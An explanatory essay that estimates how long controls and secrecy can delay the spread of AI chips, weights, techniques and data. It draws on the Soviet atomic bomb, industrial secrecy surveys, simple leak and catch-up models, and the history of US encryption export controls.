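# Which AI inputs can be kept from spreading, and for how long

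## Four inputs, and how a delay is measured

Companies build advanced AI models from four inputs: specialised chips, the weights of models they have already trained, training techniques, and datasets. Governments and developers try to keep each of these from spreading. US export controls forbid sending many advanced chips abroad without a licence. Developers guard the weights of their best models, and many publish little about how they trained those models. Governments may worry about a military competitor or about criminals gaining a new weapon, while companies usually want to protect their revenue. Smugglers, spies, departing employees and rival researchers all weaken these barriers, so the practical question is how much time a barrier adds before someone else has the same input.

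### From inputs to a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing nodes joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software shows the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

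AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, designed for training or running large models. The amount of calculation available is called "compute". Datasets supply the examples, which include text, images, computer code, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and practice tasks with solutions that a program can check. Training techniques are the methods and design know-how that make a model better, or cheaper to train, with the same chips and data. These techniques have grown in importance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier gains came largely from making models bigger. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of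 dollars.

Weights are an output of this process and an input to the next one. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training again. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others offer closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service.

A stolen file of model weights is useless without chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it at that precision requires holding all two terabytes in chip memory, which takes at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Controls on chips therefore also limit what a thief can do with stolen weights.

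### What makes an input hard to keep

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can exclude other people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies both tests to AI. Running a program does not use up a chip, but an hour of chip time used by one firm is unavailable to everyone else, and whoever has the machine can disconnect it. Data and algorithms have both properties only while their owner keeps them private. Once they are published, anyone can use them without leaving less for others. The four inputs also differ in how much a copy costs, where they are physically located, how many organisations could make them, and whether something else could replace them.

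| | AI chips | Weights | Training techniques | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one user leave less for others? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost of one more copy | Full cost of manufacture | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for code; some teaching for the rest | Almost nothing |
| Where it sits | In a physical object | In a file | In code, documents and people's heads | In files, sometimes very large ones |
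| Who could make it afresh | Very few manufacturers | Developers with hundreds of millions of dollars, for a leading model | A strong research group with compute to test ideas | Almost anyone for public web text; far fewer for costly expert material |
| What might replace it | Slower chips in larger numbers | Another model | A different method with the same effect | Other data, including text that models write |

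A company can keep its weights on a limited set of machines and monitor what leaves them, but it can't confine a technique this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that know-how is spread across source code, documentation, messages, experimental systems and staff, and that some of it will pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study identifies 44 ways of attacking this know-how. Its central remedy is to let each person see only the part they need. Against the most capable states, it would add isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years to prepare, and a laboratory that adopted them all would presumably slow its own research.

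These properties alone suggest that chips are the easiest of the four to hold back and techniques the hardest. Weights are harder to rank because they can be copied as easily as any other file, but a rival without them would have to spend an enormous amount to train its own model. Datasets vary too much to rank as a group.

### Five routes, and the quickest one left

An input can reach a follower through theft or smuggling, as when someone copies a file or ships chips with false papers. The follower may also buy or rent it legally, for instance by hiring computing time in a foreign data centre. Sometimes the owner releases it deliberately, in a paper or as open weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall weights after that. Another team may also rediscover a method independently, often by working from the same public research. Finally, the follower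 may use a substitute that achieves the same end. One example is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model.

Most controls block only some of these routes, and the follower takes the quickest one left. Suppose a rival could steal a technique six months after its discovery, or work it out independently in nine. Perfect security against theft then adds three months to the delay. If working it out would take five years, the same security adds four and a half years. The value of security therefore depends heavily on how hard the technique is to rediscover.

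### Raw lag and delay

The raw lag is the time between the first holder having something and a follower having its equal. It needs only two dates, and often both are public. When researchers measure how many months one country's models trail another's, they are measuring a raw lag. The delay is the part of the raw lag that a control or secrecy caused:

> delay = (date the follower succeeds with the control) − (date it would have succeeded without the control)

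We know when a follower obtained an input under a control, but we have to estimate when it would have done so without one. A follower may be late because it started late, had less money, made mistakes or did not much want the input, and it would have been late for those reasons even without the control. The delay caused by a control can even be negative, if a ban pushes a government into funding an industry it would otherwise have neglected.

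This reference calls a delay *brief* if it is under one year, *medium* if it is one to three years, and *durable* if it is longer. These cut-offs are its own convention. They apply only to delays, and the history of the atomic bomb shows how misleading applying them to raw lags would be.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a raw lag of four years and six weeks. The United States had tried to keep its work secret and to corner the supply of uranium. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime Manhattan Project, secured 97% of the world's known uranium. These measures do not necessarily account for the whole four years.

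Secrecy about the design can't account for much of that time, because the design had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project. Soviet designers built to that design, though they checked everything themselves because they couldn't be sure the description was reliable.

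The Soviet Union lacked a nuclear industry. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and that in August 1945 Moscow did not know where its uranium would come from. The project had perhaps a thousand people early that year. By 1951 it occupied more than 600,000, many of them in mining or prospecting. Its scientists first aimed for a bomb in 1947, but then trouble with plutonium production shut their first reactor for a year. The crash programme took four years to produce a bomb, which the review in The New York Review of Books notes is about as long as the Manhattan Project took. A country facing no controls might have taken nearly as long.

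Investigators and historians have separately estimated how much time the spies saved. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put it at 18 months or more. It reasoned that the American project would have been about that much further along if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimates of when the Soviets would have had a bomb without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of between 16 and 40 months. The two estimates are compatible, but Holloway's deserves more weight because he had Soviet archives and interviews with participants.

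These estimates compare the actual date, 1949, with the date under watertight secrecy, so they don't measure the delay that American secrecy caused. To measure that, we have to compare 1949 with the date if Washington had published everything, and that date is much harder to estimate. It would probably have been somewhat earlier than 1949, but not by much, since Moscow had the bomb design and was waiting for ore and reactors. Open publication of American reactor engineering might have spared the Soviets some trouble, because Fuchs knew more about uranium enrichment than about plutonium production, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could not establish that any spy had filled the gap.

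A raw lag that looks durable may contain a much shorter delay. Even complete secrecy would have added only a medium amount of time over most of the range of estimates.

Control of uranium may have delayed the Soviet project more than the secrecy did. Gordin judges that it hampered the project significantly. Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, said this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. According to Holloway's interview, American forces had removed ten times as much from another part of the future Soviet zone. Still, the Soviet Union had never prospected seriously for uranium, so it would have been short of it under any policy. Uranium also turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked, and in 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in eastern Germany.

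Two further complications carry over to AI. First, a country can obtain a secret without using it. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Second, secrecy can reveal that there is something to hide. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals and rightly concluded that there was a secret project.

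The length of a delay also depends on what "succeeds" means in the definition. Gordin shows that American forecasters kept repeating "five years" but were referring to different milestones: basic knowledge, a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile, or a bomb that could reach the United States. With AI, the delay before a follower gets a few smuggled chips is different from the delay before it has enough of them to train a leading model.

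### What a short delay is worth

A delay of a few months can be useful if somebody has a plan for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. If defenders get an agent like that six months before attackers do, they can fix many of the flaws in advance. If both get it at the same time, defenders have to fix the flaws while attackers are already looking for them. Other preparations the report lists, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats, will probably take longer than a few months, but an early start still helps.

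The atomic monopoly is an example of a government using such time poorly. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, and Moscow knew from Fuchs how few there were. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway's finding that Washington never devised a clear strategy for using them to win concessions.

It also counted on more time than it had. In the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), the US Air Force economist Raymond Franck writes that the early policy of containing the Soviet Union assumed a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away. The 1949 Soviet test, the communist victory in China and the outbreak of the Korean War forced a major review of that policy. Groves, who knew more of the secrets than anyone, had told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy.

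## Surveys and models of how long secrets last

Groves had to guess about one rival and one weapon. Commercial secrets are far more numerous, and in the 1980s and 1990s economists surveyed the companies that kept them. The surveys give a rough idea of how fast industrial know-how spreads, though none covers anything like a modern AI laboratory. Simple mathematical models help apply the findings to AI because they separate the factors that determine how long a secret lasts.

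### How soon rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the new product or process worked within about a year.

A competitor that knows how a product works still has more to do before it can sell its own version. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports a 1981 study he carried out with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitation for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

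Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had built up know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

The study's 70% compares the imitator's development time, counted from the start of its own research, with the innovator's, so it does not directly give the lag between their launches. Suppose an innovator takes three years from first research to launch. A rival that starts on launch day and needs 70% as long will launch about 25 months later. If the rival hears of the project halfway through, and can work just as fast with less to copy, it will launch only about seven months after the innovator. Early news of what a competitor is attempting can therefore shorten the lag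 more than a detailed description of the finished product.

Mansfield and his colleagues also asked firms how long patents had delayed imitators, and the estimates varied widely. The firms put the delay at less than a few months for about half of the innovations and at four years or more for about 15%.

### Secrecy and head starts

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 industries to rate several ways of protecting an invention from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new manufacturing processes, a head start over competitors scored 5.1, secrecy 4.3 and patents 3.5. For new products, a head start scored 5.4, patents 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. Secrecy works better for processes because a process can stay inside the factory, while customers can take a product apart and its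 maker wants to advertise what is new about it.

The managers also estimated how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to affect the market. The table sorts 129 industries by their managers' median estimate for unpatented innovations.

| Time to duplicate | Major process | Typical process | Major product | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2 | 8 | 3 | 18 |
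| 6 to 12 months | 20 | 66 | 22 | 67 |
| 1 to 3 years | 84 | 47 | 89 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 17 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Over 5 years | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Timely duplication impossible | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In most industries, then, a competitor could match a typical innovation within a year, while a major one took between one and three.

Levin and colleagues also asked how firms learn about a rival's technology. Managers gave the highest rating to doing their own research (4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products). Leaks through people clearly mattered too. Hiring away the rival's researchers scored about 4, and conversations with its employees 3.6.

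*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) found that American firms had come to rely much more on secrecy since the earlier survey. It analysed answers that 1,478 industrial laboratories gave in 1994. The laboratories estimated the share of innovations that each method had effectively protected, instead of rating the methods on a seven-point scale. For products, secrecy and a head start each scored just over 50%, and patents came last among the main methods. For processes, secrecy was clearly first. Of the 33 industries that could be compared across the two surveys, none had ranked secrecy first or second for protecting products in the earlier one, but 24 did in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, although more firms were now worried about how much a patent application discloses.

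Managers rated secrecy highly even though details usually leaked within a year, because they were judging it as a way to make money. A company that sells a product for a year without competition may recover its costs and have a better version ready by then. But a year is too short for a government that wants to keep a capability from a military rival for ten years.

### What industrial surveys can tell us about AI

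A training technique is more like a manufacturing process than a product, because the developer of a closed model sells the model's answers and keeps the technique in-house. The survey results for processes are therefore a better guide than those for products. They suggest that secrecy is worth having, and that a rival's own research is a bigger threat than its hiring of the developer's staff. The surveys differ on whether secrecy protects a process better than a head start does, since the managers in Levin's survey ranked a head start first and the laboratories surveyed in 1994 ranked secrecy first.

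However, the surveys are a poor guide to how many months an AI secret will last. Imitating a drug or a machine involves pilot plants, factories and a marketing campaign, and Mansfield counted all of these in the cost of imitation. Copying a training technique requires none of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from an organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months.

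The surveys also describe ordinary commercial competition. Mansfield's 1981 study covered only legal imitation, so it does not show what a determined intelligence service could achieve. Levin and colleagues left out companies without publicly traded shares, including most start-ups, and managers within the same industry often disagreed. Attitudes also differ between countries. Cohen and colleagues report that Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods. Managers can also report only the leaks they have noticed.

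Knowledge takes time to spread even when nobody keeps it secret. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long scientific papers took to attract citations. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* (Caballero and Jaffe, 1993) used patent citations and a different method, and found an average lag of only one to two years. Nobody was hiding the papers, so part of any raw lag is the time people need to notice an idea, understand it and use it.

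### How long a group can keep a secret

A simple formula shows how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose n people know it, and each has the same chance p of leaking it in any given year. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. For the secret to survive t years, all n people have to keep quiet in every one of those years, so:

> P(leak within t years) = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

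If 500 people know a secret and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% within one year and 86% within two. The 0.2% figure is illustrative, but it describes a trustworthy workforce, in which 499 out of every 500 people keep quiet in a given year. To hold the risk below 10% for three years, each person's chance of leaking would have to fall to about one in 14,000 per year.

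Reducing the number of people who know the secret is more practical. With 50 people instead of 500, the chance of a leak within a year drops from 63% to under 10%, and a leak becomes more likely than not after about seven years instead of eight months. For this reason, the main remedy proposed in the RAND study of AI know-how is to let each employee see only part of a technique.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, which is doubtful. A round of layoffs or a quarrel among the founders can raise the risk for everybody at once. Laboratories also differ in ways that outsiders can't see. If half of them are careful, with an individual risk of 0.02%, and half are careless, with a risk of 0.38%, the average is still 0.2%, but the chance that a randomly chosen laboratory leaks within a year is 47% instead of 63%. The chance is lower because careless laboratories will often leak more than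 once, and only the first leak matters.

A secret that has survived its first year is also more likely to be in a careful laboratory. In this example, its chance of leaking in the second year is about 20%, compared with 63% again if all laboratories had the same risk. Secrets that have already lasted are therefore less likely to leak than new ones, at least while the staff and security stay the same.

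Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. Former employees remember the secrets they learned, so a laboratory that replaces 100 of its 500 people each year has 700 people who could leak them by the third year. Hackers may not need an insider. But a leak doesn't always let the follower succeed. Moscow left the leaked British report on the atomic bomb unused in 1941, and some techniques depend on practical skill that a document can't convey.

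### When several routes compete

A follower might learn a technique through a leak, by rediscovering it, or by reading about it once somebody publishes it. Suppose each route has a constant yearly rate. If the only route had a rate of 0.3, the average wait would be 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 years. Leaks would have that rate if about 150 people knew the technique and each had a 0.2% chance of leaking it per year.

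If the routes are independent, their rates add up, because each one gives the follower another chance in every month that passes:

> expected wait = 1 ÷ (leak rate + rediscovery rate + publication rate)

If a technique's annual rates are 0.3 for leaks, 1.5 for rediscovery and 0.2 for publication, the total is 2, so a follower's expected wait is half a year. If the company stops every leak, the total falls to 1.7 and the expected wait rises to about seven months. The gain is only about a month because most followers would have worked out the technique themselves anyway.

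The table shows how this gain grows as rediscovery slows, with the leak and publication rates kept as they were.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Wait with leaks | Wait without leaks | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 5 months |
| 0.1 | 20 months | 40 months | 20 months |

The rediscovery rate depends partly on how many teams are capable of the work. In most of the industries that Levin and colleagues surveyed, managers thought three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. Five teams with a rate of 0.3 each have a combined rate of 1.5. The combined rate applies only if successful teams publish; otherwise, only the follower's own rate counts, and the secret lasts longer.

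In practice, the rate at which secrets are rediscovered changes over time. Rediscovery becomes easier as public research advances, and it can speed up suddenly when rivals learn that something is possible, even if no details get out. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put more effort into it.

The routes also affect one another. Unpublished research can't give other teams clues, so a halt to publication may slow rediscovery as well. If a halt removed the publication route and halved the rediscovery rate from 1.5 to 0.75, the expected wait would rise from six months to more than eleven, with leaks unchanged. In this example, holding back papers gains much more time than stopping spies, but the company would lose outside researchers' improvements to its methods.

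How long a secret lasts can differ widely from the average. If the rates are constant and the average is six months, there is a 15% chance that the secret is gone within one month and a 14% chance that it lasts more than a year. A government that needed the full six months to prepare its defences would run out of time in 63% of cases.

Once a follower has the technique, it still has to train a model with it, which Epoch AI suggests could plausibly take three months. The raw lag includes that time, but the delay from secrecy doesn't, because the follower would have needed it even if the technique had been public.

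### How cheaper training wears down a compute barrier

A technique can leak in a single conversation, but a shortage of compute takes longer to overcome. That shortage matters less each year, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the falling cost to better hardware, which provides more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms, which achieve more with each calculation.

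The combined savings can be large. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing time to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match that performance for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues point out that these savings have two effects. A fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more organisations can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also produces a better model, so organisations that were already ahead can advance further (the performance effect).

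The access effect makes it possible to estimate how long a compute barrier lasts. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, it can train an equally good model once the compute required has fallen tenfold. With the same efficiency gain every year, the time this takes is:

> t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, about 2.5 times per year, a tenfold gap lasts two and a half years. Progress in today's language models may well be faster or slower. The gap would last 17 months at five times per year and 12 months at ten times per year.

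Cheaper hardware shortens the wait further. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, which, combined with the gain in algorithms, would cut the wait from two and a half years to about 22 months. A country under export controls may not get the full benefit, because it can't freely buy the newest chips.

Tenfold gaps in compute are realistic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But export controls may not explain all of such a gap, since a follower may also have less money. Suppose that without controls the follower would have had a third of the leader's compute. At a yearly gain of 2.5 times, it would have needed 14 months to catch up with the leader's original model. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it needs 30 months, so the controls caused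 a delay of 16 months, which is medium.

The leader benefits from the same savings during this time. When the follower matches the original model, a leader with a constant budget can train one that would have required ten times as much compute at the start. As Epoch AI puts it, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap" if both sides gain equally. Leaders have also tended to raise their spending faster than others, which widens the gap for the next generation of models. The follower can shorten its wait by raising its own spending. If it doubles its compute every year, it will match the original model in 17 months instead of 30.

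These calculations assume that the follower learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does. If every technique reaches it six months late, it will match the original model after 36 months, instead of the 30 months due to compute alone. Secrecy has a much larger effect if some techniques never reach the follower. If the follower improves only half as fast in the long run (about 1.6 times per year), the wait doubles from 30 months to five years.

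A company may care only about staying ahead, but someone worried about a dangerous capability has more reason to care when others reach a fixed level, because a model that can help design a weapon remains dangerous after the leader has built a better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leader's more capable models to build defences before others reach that level, but they warn that this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers could have a large advantage even against better models.

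The leader's advantage also shrinks where further improvement has little use. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so additional compute has brought almost no benefit and smaller organisations have been able to catch up. A leader can also remove the compute barrier to training at any time by releasing its weights.

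## Cryptography: export rules and secret methods

Few technologies are harder to confine than encryption software, because it is free to copy and a follower doesn't need special hardware to run it. The United States still restricted its export for about fifty years, and intelligence agencies kept some of the underlying mathematics secret. Dated records of both efforts make it possible to estimate how long each delayed the spread of encryption.

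### Key length and the munitions rules

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. The scrambling follows a fixed recipe, the cipher, and the key is a string of bits (zeros and ones) that the cipher mixes with the message. If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until a readable message appears. Each extra bit doubles the work:

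> number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, describes how an MIT student found such a key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested more than 830,000 keys per second and would have needed 15 days to try every key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years, and trying every 128-bit key more than 10^25 years.

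After the Second World War, governments and armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment, and US law treated it as a munition. According to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a company needed a State Department export licence for each product and customer, which could take months. Officials could refuse even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent elsewhere. By contrast, the Commerce Department, which handled goods with both civilian and military uses, had to take foreign suppliers into account.

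The munitions rules covered software and technical descriptions as well as machines, but they did not limit what encryption Americans could use within the United States. They also made exceptions for banks abroad, which could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and for foreign branches of American companies, which could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than 40 bits.

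The 40-bit limit for ordinary software dates from 1992. That year, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Under it, mass-market programs would get quick approval if they used one of two RSA ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with keys of at most 40 bits. The National Research Council committee found no analysis behind that number and suspected it was a political compromise.

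A personal computer of 1992 could crack a 40-bit key in about a month, so customers held to that limit had little protection against anyone targeting a particular message. But Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would have been a serious obstacle to mass surveillance. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to check whether a message is worth recording, which is too little time to break a key. The NSA therefore had reason to care how many people encrypted their messages, as well as how strong the encryption was.

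### From PGP to the rules of 2000

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer working alone, got round the rules. He had no previous experience in cryptography, but he wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. Zimmermann (2021) recalls sending it to a couple of friends the day before it appeared on the Internet. Volunteers helped improve it, and by September 1992 they had released a second version in ten foreign languages.

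Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the export law. He said he had not put PGP on the Internet himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in an easily scanned typeface, and the government did nothing to stop it. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, in a letter that Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, quoted in *News Release* (1996). Zimmermann said the investigation had made PGP more popular.

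RSA Data Security sold software containing the RC4 cipher but kept the design a trade secret until September 1994, when an anonymous writer posted working source code. Sterndark (1994) reposted the code in an Internet discussion group a few days later and, in mock outrage, accused the culprits of reverse engineering, or working out the design from the finished product. King (1994) reported in *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article, that neither the company nor outside experts thought existing networks were in danger. A well-designed cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret, so RSA lost a commercial advantage without its customers becoming less secure.

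In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA publicly broke the export version of the encryption that Netscape, then a leading web browser, used for online orders. He recovered the name and address in a test message by searching just over half of the possible 40-bit keys. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Doligez noted that many people had access to that much computing power.

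In 1996, the National Research Council's committee recommended looser rules, including easy export of products with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher since 1977. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and many opponents of the controls had expected it to back the government. The same year, a federal district court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish the source code of a new cipher online and argued that requiring a licence for this violated his right to free speech.

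The US government moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, but the licensing staff moved too, so the industry doubted that much would change. For 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The government eased the 56-bit rule further in September 1998, but by then customers around the world expected 128 bits.

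An appeals court also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but it withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. A bill to relax the controls had already passed five House committees when the administration gave way in September and announced that it would change the rules itself. The government then persuaded the court that the new rules left nothing to decide. As a result, no higher court has settled in that case whether the old controls on source code were constitutional.

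The new regulations came into force on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell widely available products abroad after a single review, whatever the key length, and anyone who published open source code only had to notify the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists controls that remained: advance reviews, reports after export, and a licence process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations.

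### How much time the rules bought

Critics argued that the controls had never worked. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called them futile at best. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, dismissed the claim that the controls stopped expertise from spreading, arguing that cryptography was an international science and that most of its conferences took place outside the United States.

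The best evidence for this view is a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had counted in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work. The count is easy to check because the survey lists every product, but the finding that foreign products were on average as good as American ones depends more on the researchers' judgement.

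The National Research Council committee had been less impressed by the products in the earlier survey. It found serious weaknesses in several just by reading their brochures and manuals. One British program accepted keys of a single character, and a manual for another foreign product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". However, the committee had no reason to believe that comparable American products were better.

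In some cases the controls created the foreign competition. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market for Internet banking software, according to a US government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that routed web traffic around the browser's 40-bit encryption and protected it with 128-bit RC4.

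This evidence shows that a foreigner who wanted strong encryption could get it. The controls mainly affected how many people used it, which this evidence doesn't measure. The National Research Council committee noted that few foreign vendors built encryption into general-purpose software, while more than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or operating system, and American companies decided what to include.

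The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected many wouldn't bother.

Netscape's browser gives a rough measure of the delay. By February 1996 the company was selling a boxed version in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit keys. The version that anybody could download had to stay within the export limits, because foreigners could download it too. The general limit on key length lasted until January 2000, so ordinary users abroad waited almost four years for encryption that the company already sold at home. Netscape would have had little reason to make a weaker version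 without the rules, so they caused nearly all of that delay, which is just long enough to count as durable. But the rules caused almost no delay after June 1991 for someone willing to install PGP.

Hardly anyone used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal, which is a reasonable objection to crediting the controls with so much. The committee attributed the low use to some mixture of indifference and export rules. But the controls had weakened American products too, so the American figures are a poor guide to what would have happened without controls. Indifference also matters less once software includes encryption, because a browser that encrypts by default protects even people who have never thought about it.

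Diffie and Landau go further, concluding that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their view carries some weight because they opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain if the controls were removed. But forty years is probably too high an estimate of the delay, because there was little civilian demand for encryption during most of that time.

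How well the policy worked also depends on its purpose. It did little to keep strong encryption from hostile governments, since the major powers used their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice. The National Research Council committee added that the "rogue" states of most interest to American intelligence were also the least likely to have qualms about pirating American software. But the policy did keep most of the world's messages readable for several more years.

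### Leftover weaknesses in 2015

Software written to satisfy the export rules remained in use long after the rules had changed. A browser and a secure website must first agree on a secret key, which they can do by exchanging numbers derived from a large prime. The export rules had limited that prime to 512 bits. An attacker can break the exchange by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every key, so 512 bits gives much less protection here than in an ordinary cipher.

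By 2015, almost no browser would request the old export mode, but many servers still supported it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that 8.4% of 539,000 popular secure websites scanned that March did so. The paper also introduces Logjam, an attack that exploits this support. An attacker positioned between browser and server changes the browser's opening message to request the export mode. The server replies with a 512-bit prime, but the signed part of the reply doesn't identify the mode, so the browser treats the weak prime as a normal one and continues the connection.

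The attacker then has to solve the mathematical problem before the connection times out. Most of that work depends only on the prime, and 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. After a week of preparation for one prime, Adrian and colleagues could break each connection that used it in about a minute. FREAK, an attack that other researchers had found shortly before, used a bug in several browsers to force them into a different export mode. Breaking a key took several hours, but the attack affected more servers.

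The more common of the two weak primes was added to Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005, five years after the limits had ended. Developers had kept supporting the export modes so that new software would work with old software. As a result, a policy meant to expose foreign messages in the 1990s also exposed American websites fifteen years after its repeal.

### Two methods that stayed secret

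Export rules applied to products whose principles were already public. Intelligence agencies had earlier tried to keep some of those principles secret, including the key exchange that Logjam attacked.

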